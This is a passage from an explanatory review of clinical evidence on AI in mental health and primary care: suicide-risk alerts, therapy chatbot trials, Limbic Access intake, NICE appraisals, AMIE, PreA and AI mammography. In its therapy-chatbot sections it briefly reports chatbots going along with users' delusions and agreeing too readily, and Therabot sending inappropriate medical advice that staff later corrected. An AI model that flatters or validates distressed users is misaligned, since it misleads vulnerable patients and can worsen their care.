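The trial can't show whether the alerts prevented suicide attempts, because the researchers found no record of an attempt or of suicidal thoughts in either group in the 30 days after the visits. The model's average predicted risk was a little over 3%, which would mean about 19 attempts among the 561 patients. Some patients may have had care elsewhere that Vanderbilt's records didn't capture, but the model probably also overestimated the risk in these clinics. Walsh, Johnson and colleagues (2021), in *Prospective Validation of an Electronic Health Record–Based, Real-Time Suicide Risk Model*, had already found that its performance varied between clinical settings and that it needed recalibration before use in a new one.

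A larger trial will test a risk model among mental health patients in three American health systems. *Study protocol for a stepped-wedge, randomized controlled trial* describes the current process there, which typically starts with the PHQ-9 questionnaire. Clinicians are expected to fully assess a patient who reports thoughts of death or self-harm on more than half the days or nearly every day. If the patient skips the questionnaire or denies such thoughts, the process may stop. A model that uses other information could give clinicians a reason to ask again, although a patient who hid suicidal thoughts on a form may also hide them in person.

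## Trials of AI-delivered therapy exercises and of human support

Therapy trials mostly rely on questionnaires such as the PHQ-9, which patients fill in before and after treatment, whereas cancer screening trials can count the tumours each method found or missed. Many people with depression or anxiety feel better after a few weeks whatever they do, so a therapy trial's result depends heavily on what the comparison group received.

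### From prompt to feedback

Suppose a manager walks past an employee without a greeting, and the employee thinks, "She's going to fire me." A scripted program takes the employee through the first prompts of a thought record and might then list common thinking errors. If the employee picks "mind reading", a rule selects the messages written for that choice, such as a request for evidence against the thought. The request would be the same if the thought were about a spouse or an exam. At the end, the employee rates their anxiety again, and the program shows one of two closing messages, depending on whether the rating has dropped.

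Woebot was one of the best-known early therapy chatbots. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health* describes it as a guided self-help program, delivered in brief conversations by a character that is explicitly not a human or a therapist.

A language model can respond to what the person wrote. If they mentioned that the manager praised their report on Tuesday, the model can ask how that fits with being fired. It can also write a poor reply just as fluently. It might supply the more realistic thought itself, leaving the person nothing to practise, or agree that the manager sounds hostile, much as some chatbots went along with delusions in simulated conversations. In a Danish study of complete CBT sessions, chatbots could complete the basic steps but struggled to adapt them to the individual, according to PsyPost's *Study finds AI chatbots can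 conduct basic therapy sessions*.

*AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder* (Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring, 2026) describes a Swedish trial in which participants worked through an online module and submitted their homework. About once a week, some of them received written feedback that a language model had drafted in place of a therapist and a licensed psychologist had read. The exercises were the same for everyone.

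### The Therabot trial

Therabot is a smartphone chatbot from Dartmouth College. *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (Dartmouth, 2025) describes the Therabot trial as the first of a generative AI therapy chatbot. If a user writes about feeling nervous and overwhelmed, Therabot might suggest stepping back to ask why. If it detects suicidal thoughts, it offers a button for contacting emergency services or a crisis line.

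Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau (2025), in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, used social media adverts to recruit 210 American adults with major depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers randomly assigned 106 to Therabot and 104 to a waiting list. Therabot prompted its users daily for four weeks, and they could keep using it without prompts for another four.

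After four weeks, participants with depression had improved by an average of 6.1 points on the PHQ-9 with Therabot and 2.6 points on the waiting list. After eight weeks, the improvements were 7.9 and 4.2 points. Therabot users with anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder also improved more than people on the waiting list. Use was high for a mental health app. In the Therabot group, 95% of participants tried it, and they sent an average of 260 messages and spent about six hours on it.

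Users also rated their therapeutic alliance with Therabot, meaning the bond they felt and how far they agreed with it on the goals and tasks of treatment. The average was 3.59 out of 5, which Heinz and colleagues considered comparable to ordinary outpatient therapy. But nobody in the trial rated a human therapist, so the comparison is with patients in other studies. People who answer an advert for a therapy app may be easier to please than people referred to a clinic, and a chatbot that agrees too readily might also score well.

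Staff and clinicians examined all of Therabot's responses shortly after they were sent. Nicholas Jacobson, the study's senior researcher, personally monitored every message, according to MedPath's *First clinical trial shows AI therapy bot effective for depression and anxiety*. Staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct an inappropriate response, such as medical advice. They made these corrections by contacting the participant, who had already received the faulty message.

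The 28 interventions came from roughly 27,000 user messages, or about one per 1,000. A service that read a random 1% of messages would have had a 75% chance of missing every exchange that needed action. Reading every exchange would take about 110 hours at 15 seconds each, or about an hour per user, which is much less than a course of weekly therapy. The trial tested a chatbot with a person reading along, so an app without that person might be less safe. Heinz has said that no generative AI is ready to work fully autonomously in mental health care.

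### Why beating a waiting list doesn't show equality with a therapist

Nobody in the trial saw a therapist, so it can't support the headline of one report on it, *Mental Health AI Chatbot Rivals Human-Based Therapy in Less Time* (2025). After four weeks, people with depression did 3.5 PHQ-9 points better with Therabot than on a waiting list. The two treatments are equally good if a therapist would also have helped the same people by 3.5 points more than waiting, but Therabot is well behind if a therapist would have helped them by 6 points more.

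Taking the therapist's figure from an older trial doesn't solve the problem, because that trial will have had different patients and a different sort of waiting list. People told to wait may put off looking for other help, which makes any treatment look better by comparison. Those who get the treatment may report feeling better partly because they know they were treated.

The Swedish trial shows that improvement relative to a waiting list can be weak evidence that the AI itself helped, because participants who used the same online programme without feedback also improved. Every group started with an average score of around 40 on a 68-point scale of social anxiety. After nine weeks, the average was 28 in the group that received AI-drafted feedback, 24 in the group that received no feedback, and still 40 on the waiting list.

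### Trials with an active comparison

*The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression*, a meta-analysis of many trials, found a small average improvement in depression, though results varied widely from trial to trial.

The first Woebot trial, *Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults* (Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile, 2017), assigned 70 students to either two weeks of Woebot or a self-help e-book. Depression fell 0.44 standard deviations more with Woebot. A later trial reported that four weeks of Woebot was non-inferior to a clinician-led CBT group, but *Digital Conversational Agents for the Mental Health of Treatment-Seeking Youth*, a review that describes both trials, notes that the later one reported no significance testing. Without a margin and a confidence interval, like those the MASAI researchers set out for breast screening,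 "non-inferior" means only that the averages looked similar.

A general chatbot is a tougher comparison for a therapy chatbot than an e-book. In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) assigned 185 adults to a chatbot built for solution-focused therapy, to ordinary ChatGPT, or to questionnaires alone. Over three weeks, both chatbots reduced depression. Some of the benefit may therefore come from having any attentive conversation rather than from the therapeutic design that developers advertise.

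Few trials so far have compared AI directly with human support, and most are small. *A Pilot Randomized Controlled Trial of AI-Delivered vs. Human-delivered iCBT for Depression* compared AI with peer counsellors, who aren't therapists, in 90 young adults. With so few participants, researchers can estimate the difference between two groups only to within about half a standard deviation either way, which is more than Woebot's advantage over the e-book.

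The most striking result in the AI's favour comes from *A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support Large-Language Model Performance in Psychotherapy Interactions* (Rollwage, Juchems and colleagues, 2026), which reported that AI agents made by Limbic scored higher than licensed CBT therapists on a standard scale of therapeutic skill. Each of the 227 adults in the trial had one text session with either an AI or one of six therapists, according to Emora Health's *AI outperformed therapists*. Text suits a language model better than a therapist who normally works with voices and faces, and six therapists are too few to represent a profession. Limbic also ran the study on its own product. A high rating for a session doesn't show that the patient will recover.

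*Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators of conversational AI–based mental health* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these trials, which also has the longest follow-up. The trial involved 977 distressed university students in Israel. For 12 weeks, a third of them used Kai, a chatbot that works through WhatsApp or iMessage, a third attended weekly group therapy led by a clinical psychologist, and a third were on a waiting list. An earlier paper, *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues), appears to describe the same trial, with 995 students and very similar results.

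| Average score | Kai | Group therapy | Waiting list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety (GAD-7) at the start | 7.2 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Anxiety after 12 weeks | 6.3 | 8.7 | 8.7 |
| Anxiety three months later | 6.2 | 8.5 | 8.8 |
| Depression (PHQ-9) at the start | 7.6 | 8.2 | 7.9 |
| Depression after 12 weeks | 6.7 | 7.9 | 8.9 |
| Depression three months later | 6.5 | 8.0 | 8.8 |

Kai users did about two points better on anxiety than students in group therapy. More than half of that gap arose because anxiety rose in the therapy groups, by as much as it did on the waiting list, so group therapy was a weak comparison for anxiety. Each group had about 20 members, which left about four and a half minutes per student in a 90-minute session. Group therapy did help with depression, and Kai's advantage over it on that measure was not statistically significant by the trial's own threshold.

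Kai's users improved by less than a point on each questionnaire, partly because most started with only mild symptoms. Among participants who first scored 10 or more on the GAD-7, 57% of Kai users scored below 10 after 12 weeks, compared with 10% in group therapy and 7% on the waiting list. The difference persisted at the three-month follow-up, although only 64% of all participants responded.

Shoshani and colleagues call the trial preregistered, but they report that data collection began on 10 April 2025, and the ISRCTN record, *Testing an AI emotional support companion for university students' psychological wellbeing* (2025), gives the registration date as 12 May. The Jerusalem Post reported that the researchers worked with Kai's maker. The registration also describes a second experiment comparing Kai with individual counselling, which would be a much better test of whether Kai can match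 a therapist.

Licensed clinicians oversaw Kai through a form of exception review. They read conversations that software had flagged for signs of acute distress, and could contact the student. The paper doesn't report how many conversations the software flagged or how long clinicians spent on them. *Conversational AI platform provides Modest Mental Health Benefits in Students* (Baranwal, 2026) reports no serious adverse effects in the trial, but the trial had excluded anyone who was acutely suicidal or psychotic.

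Kai could have saved only a little staff time. Twelve 90-minute sessions for 20 students take 18 hours of a psychologist's time, or 54 minutes per student. Apart from preparation and paperwork, Kai couldn't have saved more than that even if it had needed no clinicians.

### What a person's feedback adds

Researchers can measure what human support adds by giving everyone the same exercises and varying only the support. In 2021, Karyotaki and colleagues pooled individual patients' data from trials of internet CBT for depression. Patients who had guidance from a person scored 0.8 points lower on the PHQ-9 after treatment than those who worked alone, but there was no longer a clear difference six and twelve months later. Guidance mattered more for patients who started with a score of 10 or more, and made little difference to those with milder symptoms. Hlynsson and colleagues cite another meta-analysis,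 which found that human guidance was slightly better than technological guidance at reducing symptoms and keeping people in treatment.

Their own trial compared both kinds of support within one programme for social anxiety. They recruited 263 adults and excluded anyone with severe depression or a significant risk of suicide. Ten psychology students in their last term of clinical training and three licensed psychologists wrote the human feedback. Therapists in such programmes typically spend about 20 minutes a week on each patient, which would come to three hours over this programme's nine weeks.

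| | Clinician time per patient | Average social anxiety score after nine weeks | Participants with a final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback from a therapist | About 3 hours | 24.2 | 48 of 88 |
| AI-drafted feedback that a psychologist reviewed | Time to review drafts | 28.2 | 48 of 88 |
| Same programme without feedback | None | 24.4 | 20 of 44 |
| Waiting list | None | 40.0 | 37 of 43 |

In the table, AI feedback appears four points worse than a therapist's, but the table includes only people who answered the final questionnaire. An analysis that also used the weekly scores of those who dropped out put the gap at 1.2 points in the therapists' favour, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.6 points in the AI's favour to 5.9 in the therapists'. The researchers had decided beforehand to call AI feedback non-inferior only if they could rule out a gap of more than 3.3 points, and they couldn't.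 They had planned for 480 participants but stopped early, so the trial was too small to determine whether AI feedback was non-inferior.

The trial was also too small to show whether feedback helped. The group without feedback did about as well as the groups with it, but the confidence interval for the difference extends about five points one way and nearly seven the other. If feedback does little in this programme, AI feedback could match a therapist's because neither has much effect. Dropout was also inconclusive, since 45% of people with feedback gave no final score, compared with 55% of those without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

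The psychologist who reviewed the AI's drafts never changed one. The drafts may all have been good enough to send, or the psychologist may have stopped reading closely, as Bainbridge would have predicted for someone who reads one acceptable draft after another. Planting a few errors in the drafts would have helped to show which explanation was right. If the drafts needed no changes, the review added nothing to the treatment except the assurance that someone had looked, and a service would be tempted to drop it.

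Patients' attitudes may be less of an obstacle than they first appear. Before treatment, 74% of the people screened for the trial found human feedback more credible than AI feedback. With the ethics authority's approval, the researchers then told half of the participants who received feedback that it came from the wrong source. Neither the actual source nor the stated source detectably affected participants' symptoms or sense of alliance.

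Harms were also similar. Participants reported an average of 4.4 negative effects with AI feedback and 3.7 with human feedback, a difference that could be due to chance. The most common was increased anxiety, as expected when a treatment asks people to face situations they fear. Eleven people, about one in ten of those who answered, reported suicidal thoughts, even though the researchers had screened for suicide risk at the start. A programme without regular contact would still need a way to detect suicidal thoughts and respond to them.

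Software with limited staff support has done well in England, although the evidence isn't randomised. Palmer, Marshall and colleagues (2025), in *Combining Artificial Intelligence and Human Support in Mental Health*, tested an anxiety programme from ieso, which provides online therapy to the NHS. They compared 299 users with records of similar patients who had waited, had face-to-face CBT or had CBT by typed messages. Users spent a median of six hours on the programme over 53 days, and their GAD-7 scores fell by an average of 5.4 points. The improvement was non-inferior to that from therapist-delivered care and was still present a month later.

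Matching can't account for every reason one person volunteers for a digital programme and another asks for a therapist. Most of the researchers also worked for ieso. The size of the fall depends on who is counted. Among the 169 people who followed the programme as intended, it was 7.4 points. If this figure and the overall one are simple averages, the other 130 improved by only about 2.8 points. A service that reported results only for people who finished would make the programme look much better than it was for everyone who started it.

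### NICE's estimate of therapist hours

In September 2024, NICE estimated that digital therapies could save almost 2,500 therapist hours for every 1,000 people treated for social anxiety, or almost two and a half hours per patient, as reported in Digital Health's *Digital mental health technologies could save NHS time, says NICE* (2024). These therapies are online CBT courses with a therapist's support, so the figure is only indirect evidence about chatbots.

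The estimate came from NHS England's data on current practice. In its earlier rapid assessments, NICE compared digital therapies with face-to-face therapy and estimated much larger savings, of around 6,000 hours per 1,000 people for anxiety disorders and 6,800 for depression. The BBC's *Online depression therapy given go-ahead in England* gives the assumptions behind such figures: four hours of a clinician's time for online anxiety treatment compared with ten for standard care, and 90 minutes compared with eight hours for depression.

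With data from practice, the estimated saving for depression fell from 6,800 hours to 600, or 36 minutes per patient. The most likely reason is that many patients with depression in NHS Talking Therapies already get brief guided self-help, so an online course often replaces care that was already short. Estimates of the effect on staffing should start from the care that patients now receive, not from a full course of therapy that many of them would never have had.

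The social anxiety figure also depends on how well the treatment works. NICE's *Committee discussion* reports that iCT-SAD, the programme recommended for social anxiety, had results comparable to standard care. But the committee considered the evidence limited for all the anxiety programmes it assessed, and warned that a less effective one could cost more in the long run. If patients for whom the online course fails went on to ten hours of face-to-face therapy each, 250 more such patients per 1,000 than after standard care would use up all 2,500 hours. The total also depends on how many patients choose a digital therapy when offered one.

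NICE allows these programmes only with support from a trained practitioner or therapist. A clinician first assesses the patient. The supporter then usually reviews the patient's progress, completed exercises and safety, by message or sometimes by phone, and gets in touch if scores worsen or the patient stops using the programme. NICE's *Eight digitally enabled therapies to treat depression and anxiety in adults* (2023) requires the supporter for iCT-SAD to be a high-intensity therapist trained in treating social anxiety, so a service can't pass the remaining hours to junior staff.

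Saving 2,500 hours for every 1,000 people treated would equal about one and a half full-time posts, if a service could use every saved hour. The same time could support about 600 more people through an online anxiety programme, at four hours each. NICE expects services to use the time to support more people, because referrals to NHS Talking Therapies more than doubled in 11 years, to 1.82 million in 2023/24.

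## Studies of AI intake with real patients

People can reach NHS Talking Therapies through a GP, by phone, by web form or, in many areas, by chatbot. The chatbot with the most published evidence is Limbic Access, from the London company Limbic. It opens on a service's website, checks the visitor's age and location, and collects the details needed for a referral. It then asks whether they want to answer more questions, including the PHQ-9, the GAD-7 and an open question about their symptoms. About 97% agree. Clinicians can read the answers before the assessment. Limbic says it has served over 500,000 patients and 45% of Talking Therapies services.

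### Assessment time and recovery with Limbic Access

*Using Conversational AI to Facilitate Mental Health Assessments and Improve Clinical Efficiency* (Rollwage, 2023) compared 21,568 patients who used an AI chatbot with 43,294 who came by other routes. All of them entered one of nine Everyturn Mental Health services between November 2021 and August 2022.

| | Chatbot | Other routes |
|---|---|---|
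| Average assessment time | 41.6 minutes | 54.4 minutes |
| Average wait for assessment | 15.2 days | 17.4 days |
| Average wait for first treatment session | 75.6 days | 80.6 days |
| Patients who dropped out | 21.9% | 26.7% |
| Patients who moved to more or less intensive treatment | 5.8% | 10.5% |
| Patients who reliably recovered | 58.0% | 27.4% |

Reliable recovery requires a large enough fall in symptoms (at least 6 points on the PHQ-9, for example) and a final score below the clinical threshold.

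The gap in recovery is much larger than a referral tool could plausibly produce, and most of it probably reflects who chose to use the chatbot. The chatbot collected only the basic details from 686 users, so their clinicians learned nothing extra from it. Those in this group who finished treatment still had a recovery rate of 46.9%. Almost two thirds of the gap therefore appears even in patients for whom the chatbot did little more than a web form would.

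Chatbot users had somewhat milder problems on average, and they may also have been more motivated. Rollwage adjusted for severity, but used only the level of treatment patients received to measure it, and had no demographic details for patients who came by other routes. To address concerns about self-selection, Rollwage cites another study, in which services with Limbic Access raised their overall recovery rates compared with similar services without it. This comparison is better evidence against self-selection by patients, although services also choose whether to buy the software.

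The saving in assessment time is more believable. Assessments averaged 40.6 minutes for patients who answered the extra questions and 52.8 minutes for those who gave only the basic details, which is nearly as long as for patients who never used the chatbot.

But Everyturn also used the answers to decide how much time to book, so someone with mild symptoms might get a shorter slot than someone with complex problems. Some of the 12.7-minute saving may therefore come from this booking rule rather than from clinicians finishing sooner, and a service with fixed-length slots might save less. Everyturn's assessments were also long to begin with, compared with the typical 30 to 45 minutes given in NICE's *Supporting documents for consultation* (2025).

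Rollwage interprets the lower rate of treatment changes as a sign of more accurate assessment. The rate is a weak measure of accuracy because it counts only moves between levels of treatment intensity. A patient with post-traumatic stress disorder who got the wrong therapy at the right intensity would count as correctly placed. The extra information also made no detectable difference to treatment changes, though only 153 of the patients who withheld it finished treatment. In a group that small, the two rates in the table correspond to about 9 and 16 patients.

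Rollwage works for Limbic, and some of the other authors helped to develop and sell the product. Everyturn staff also contributed to the paper.

### Effects on who seeks help

Habicht and colleagues, also from Limbic, published a second large study in *Nature Medicine* in 2024. They compared 14 services that used the chatbot with 14 that didn't, covering more than 129,000 patients in total. This design avoids comparing people who chose the chatbot with people who didn't.

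Referrals rose by 15% in services with the chatbot and by 6% in the others, according to Limbic's *Closing the accessibility gap to mental health treatment with AI*. *Digital front door technologies to pre-assess people before assessment*, an assessment for NICE by Fleeman, Mahon and colleagues, gives odds ratios for the same study. A ratio above 1 means referrals grew more in services with the chatbot.

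| Patients | Rise in referrals in services with the chatbot | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 15% | 1.10 (1.08 to 1.13) |
| Asian or Asian British | 39% | 1.29 (1.16 to 1.42) |
| Black or Black British | 40% | 1.35 (1.18 to 1.55) |
| Non-binary | 179% | 2.95 (2.07 to 4.21) |

Users' comments suggested that some liked not having to deal with a person, and that the chatbot helped them realise they needed treatment. The services weren't randomised, so those that bought the chatbot may also have done other things to attract referrals. Wigmore, writing for City St George's, University of London, reports that Jacqueline Sin, a professor of mental health nursing, wrote in a commentary on the study that researchers still need to make sure better access leads to good treatment for everyone.

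More referrals also mean more assessments. A service with 10,000 referrals a year would receive 900 extra people if referrals grew by 15% instead of 6%. If a third of all its patients used the chatbot, as at Everyturn, and each of their assessments took 12.7 minutes less, the service would save about 810 hours. Assessing the 900 extra people at 41.6 minutes each would take about 620 hours. Including the letters and supervision that NHS England counts as part of an assessment, the extra assessments would take far more time than the chatbot saved. Assessing more people may be good for patients, but the service would need more clinicians.

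### NICE's conditional approval

In July 2025, NICE allowed services to use Limbic Access and Wysa Digital Referral Assistant for three years with patients aged 16 and over, on condition that the companies gather more evidence. NICE's *Recommendations* require them to report every year, and NICE can withdraw its approval if they don't.

The evidence that the tools save time was weak. Limbic reported saving 12.7 minutes and Wysa 16 to 21 minutes per assessment, but Wysa's figure came from its own answers to NICE, with no comparison group. NICE's committee considered the net saving uncertain for both tools and had no figures to support the claim that they reduce administrative work. Fleeman and colleagues found only two peer-reviewed studies that compared a tool with other ways of referring, both by Limbic, and no relevant evidence on the accuracy of assessments. They found no reports of harm,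 but this is only mildly reassuring because nobody had checked the diagnoses.

Limbic objected that NICE had ignored its results on recovery and treatment changes, and offered data on more than 420,000 referrals. NICE replied that those outcomes were outside the scope of the appraisal, which went no further than the assessment, and that more favourable data wouldn't change a conditional approval.

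NICE's reviewers found no usable published economic study, so they did an exploratory calculation. Even if a tool saved no time, it would be worth its licence fee if it gained each patient 0.0003 of a quality-adjusted life year (QALY), a measure that combines length and quality of life. This gain is equivalent to about two and a half hours in full health. At the usual £20,000 per QALY, it implies a fee of roughly £6 per referral.

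The required benefit is so small that almost any improvement would justify the cost, but a small amount of harm could also cancel it out. If one patient in 1,000 lost four months of full health because of a wrong diagnosis, the loss would outweigh the gain required across all 1,000. The calculation also excludes training, promotion and digital safety checks, and NICE's experts said the safety checks can be expensive.

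NICE doesn't expect the tools to affect staffing. NHS England had argued that they save too few minutes to fit another assessment into a clinician's day, and the final recommendations say that services wouldn't use the time to shorten face-to-face assessments or offer more of them. However, Limbic's figure for the time saved comes from a provider that did book shorter assessments for some patients. Services also still need staff to handle referrals by other routes, because some people can't or won't use a chatbot. At Everyturn, two thirds of patients used those other routes.

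NICE treats the clinician's assessment as the main safeguard, but some services might not provide it. During scoping, NICE noted that some areas were using digital tools to let people start digital therapy before a clinician had assessed them, which breaches the Talking Therapies manual.

### How better averages could hide wrong diagnoses

NHS England was mainly worried about accuracy. It says that Talking Therapies services often mistake obsessive-compulsive disorder, panic disorder, social anxiety and post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) for depression or generalised anxiety. A chatbot that asks about these conditions before the assessment could help assessors recognise them. But if its summary emphasises low mood and worry, an assessor may settle on depression sooner than if they had started with an open question.

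NHS England also warned NICE against inferring from better average outcomes that diagnoses had improved, calling this an "illogical and dangerous deduction". Patients tend to do better when they find a treatment credible. If the chatbot gives the clinician more time to explain the treatment, most patients could benefit while those with a wrong diagnosis do worse.

Suppose a service treats 900 people with depression or generalised anxiety and 100 with PTSD. These recovery rates are invented:

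| | Before the chatbot | After the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Depression or generalised anxiety (900 people) | 50% | 53% |
| PTSD (100 people) | 40% | 30% |
| Everyone | 49.0% | 50.7% |

The service's overall result improves even though ten more people with PTSD fail to recover, so a manager who looked only at the bottom row would conclude that the chatbot was working well.

NICE's *Evidence generation plan for digital front door technologies* (2025) asks companies to record the diagnoses of patients who did and didn't use a tool. The draft plan didn't mention diagnoses. NHS England called this unacceptable and said there would be discussion about whether the NHS would recognise the guidance at all. NICE then added the risk of inaccurate diagnosis to its guidance.

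NHS England wanted researchers to check the clinicians' diagnoses against a recognised "gold standard" interview, but the plan asks for this only if the software itself suggests a diagnosis. Without that check, if assessors who read a chatbot's summary diagnosed PTSD less often than other assessors, researchers could see the difference but not tell which group was right.

Limbic's *Improving the Quality of Clinical Assessments in Talking Therapies Through Machine Learning* (2024) reports that the company's software identifies common conditions with 93% accuracy, based on more than 20,000 patients. This figure measures how often the software chose the appropriate extra questionnaire, such as one for a particular anxiety disorder. That is useful, but it doesn't show what assessors do with the result. Agreement with clinicians' usual diagnoses wouldn't answer NHS England's question either, because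 NHS England thinks those diagnoses are often wrong.

Better evidence has been slow to arrive. NICE's plan lists four unfinished or unpublished studies, three of Limbic Access and one of Wysa's tool. The most informative may be a comparison of Limbic Access with a version that has no AI, because a plain online form can also collect a PHQ-9 score. Much of the benefit could therefore come from asking the questions early rather than from the AI. The comparison ended in December 2024 but had no public results when NICE published its plan seven months later. Fleeman and colleagues published the full assessment in 2026 but had searched for studies in December 2024.

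The results are still pending, but the health minister Zubir Ahmed said in February 2026 that the government would create a digital front door for mental health care in the NHS App, according to Parallel Parliament's *Mental Health Services* (2026).

### AMIE in a Boston clinic

AMIE, the Google system that had done well with patient actors, conducts an open-ended medical interview, whereas Limbic Access mostly asks set questions. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, tested AMIE on 100 adults with urgent appointments at a primary care clinic of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. Google's parent company funded the study. Patients typed to AMIE up to five days before the appointment. Unlike g-AMIE, this version told them what might be wrong, to discuss with their doctor. The clinic then sent the doctor a transcript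 and a summary.

A physician, out of the patient's sight, watched every chat through a shared screen. The physician had to step in if the patient or someone else was at immediate risk of harm, the AI caused serious distress, the conversation could lead to clinical harm, or the patient asked to stop. Afterwards, the physician spoke to the patient and corrected any errors.

No physician stopped a chat, but on three occasions the supervisor added something: a question about further symptoms to rule out a possible emergency, an explanation of when the patient should seek emergency care, and a correction of AMIE's statement that a past operation was still to come. The first two addressed gaps that could matter if nobody were supervising.

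A hundred chats are also too few to rule out rare dangers. Even with no stops in 100 chats, the true rate could be as high as about 3%, or 300 in every 10,000.

The patients were at relatively low risk. Clinic staff had already identified those who needed emergency care, and the researchers excluded pregnant women and anyone with a mental health complaint, because nobody had validated AMIE for psychiatric problems. Even so, one person with a mental health concern and one with a pregnancy-related concern reached the chat, because the reason recorded for their appointment wasn't what they wanted to discuss. A clinic therefore can't rely on its booking records to keep such patients from using the chatbot.

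AMIE's diagnoses were fairly accurate. Eight weeks later, three physicians worked out each patient's final diagnosis from the medical record. AMIE's list of up to seven possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis for 90% of the 98 patients who had also seen their doctor. The final diagnosis was among the first three on the list for 75% and first for 56%. AMIE's confidence did not indicate whether it was right, as Weilnhammer and colleagues had found for other chatbots. For 52 of the 98, no test had confirmed the final diagnosis. The doctors treating these patients had usually received AMIE's list, so AMIE may have influenced some of the diagnoses that the researchers used to judge it.

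Physicians who didn't know the source rated AMIE's diagnoses and treatment plans about as highly as the doctors' for overall quality, and their safety ratings didn't differ significantly. They rated the doctors' plans more practical and cost-effective. The doctors could examine the patient and read the medical record, and many had also read AMIE's summary. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that AMIE's plans were more expensive because it had less information and so considered a wider range of illnesses.

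Doctors could not always check AMIE's work before seeing the patient. They returned surveys for 60 visits, and for 16 of these (27%) they hadn't been able to read AMIE's summary or transcript beforehand, partly because research staff had to email the documents. Doctors who did read them found them helpful in three quarters of cases, but some complained that they now had to prepare for the same patient twice.

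The study shows that a hospital can run such a system under close supervision, but it can't show whether the system saves labour. One physician supervised each chat, often after helping the patient log in, and another clinician then saw the patient as usual. The study also had no comparison group to show whether appointments became shorter. Brodeur and colleagues describe a less demanding arrangement at Alan Health, where a physician must rate each of the chatbot's replies within 15 minutes. One physician could probably cover several conversations that way, but a patient might act on a bad reply before a physician had seen it.

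Real patients gave AMIE lower ratings than actors had in earlier studies, particularly for trust. Fewer than half thought it would keep their information confidential. If patients withhold information for that reason, a summary could leave out what a clinician most needs to know.

### A randomised trial in two Chinese hospitals

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* provides the best measurement of consultation time. It reports a trial with 2,069 participants and 111 specialists at two hospitals in western China. The chatbot, PreA, which runs on an OpenAI model, asked about symptoms and medical history, then wrote a report with possible diagnoses and suggested tests. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use PreA on their own, use it with help from a medical assistant, or see the specialist without using it.

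| Average time in minutes | PreA alone | PreA with an assistant | No PreA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's chat with PreA | 3.51 | 3.48 | None |
| Doctor's reading of the report | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| Consultation | 3.14 | 3.17 | 4.41 |

PreA shortened the consultation by 76 seconds, or 29%. Doctors spent about 11 seconds longer reading PreA's reports than those in the group without PreA, which gave only the patient's age and sex, so the net saving was about 65 seconds per patient. NICE lacks this kind of figure for England. Having an assistant help patients use PreA made no measurable difference, so a hospital could probably let most patients use it on their own.

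There is also some evidence that the doctors used the time saved to see more patients. Those in the trial saw 28.5 patients per shift, compared with 24.8 for similar doctors outside it. The time saved could account for the difference. If two thirds of a doctor's first 25 patients had used PreA, the doctor would have saved about 18 minutes, and four more patients would have taken about 15. But the comparison between the two groups of doctors wasn't randomised, and doctors who join a trial may work faster or take on more patients anyway. Waiting times were about the same in both groups.

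English mental health services are unlikely to see a similar gain. In a busy Chinese outpatient clinic, the next patient is usually waiting outside, so a doctor can use any saved time immediately. Talking Therapies clinicians book a few long assessments in advance, so saved minutes are harder to use. The PreA trial also excluded people with psychological disorders, and the AMIE study excluded mental health complaints.

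The trial also doesn't show that the shorter consultations were as safe, because the researchers measured time, communication and satisfaction but didn't follow patients to see whether doctors had missed anything. PreA's reports contradicted the doctors' notes in only 3% to 6% of cases, depending on the topic, but in roughly a quarter to a third of cases the doctor had written nothing to compare with the report.

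A smaller randomised study, *Evaluation of a Retrieval-Augmented Generation-Powered Chatbot for Pre-CT Informed Consent*, found a similar time saving when a chatbot informed patients about a forthcoming CT scan. The study assigned 86 patients to learn about their scan from either a chatbot or a doctor. The chatbot group then needed a median of 120 seconds with a doctor, compared with 195 seconds for the other group. Both groups understood the information about equally well, but doctors eased patients' worries better, with an average rating of 8.3 out of 10 compared with 6.5 for the chatbot. That difference would matter more in a mental health assessment, which is also meant to engage patients in treatment.

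## Screening programmes in routine use: workload, arbitration and skill

In routine care, clinicians often decide for themselves which cases to assess with AI, whereas in a randomised trial researchers decide. Services also have to fit the software into existing rules on who reads each image and who settles disagreements, and those rules strongly affect how much work the software saves.

### When radiologists choose whether to use AI

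*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of PRAIM, a study that followed 461,818 women through Germany's breast screening programme at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. In the programme, two radiologists read each mammogram independently. If either finds it suspicious, they discuss it with a head radiologist at a consensus conference, which serves the same purpose as arbitration in England.

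The study's 119 radiologists could read each mammogram in their usual software or in an AI-supported viewer made by Vara. The researchers counted a case as AI-supported if at least one of its two readers used the viewer. That put 260,739 women in the AI group and 201,079 in the control group.

Vara's software tags the least suspicious mammograms, a little over half of the total, as "normal" in the radiologist's worklist. A "safety net" covers the most suspicious 1.5%. The radiologist first judges these images without help. If they judge them normal, an alert marks the suspicious area and prompts them to reconsider. This follows Amoei and colleagues' advice that clinicians should judge first. The "normal" tag does not follow that advice, because radiologists see it before they open the images.

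Radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts and changed their minds after 1,077. The changes led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, or about one cancer for every 11 alerts. Eisemann and colleagues write that radiologists would otherwise have missed these cancers, although the other reader might have flagged some of them. It takes two to three years of follow-up to find out how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts also pointed to cancer.

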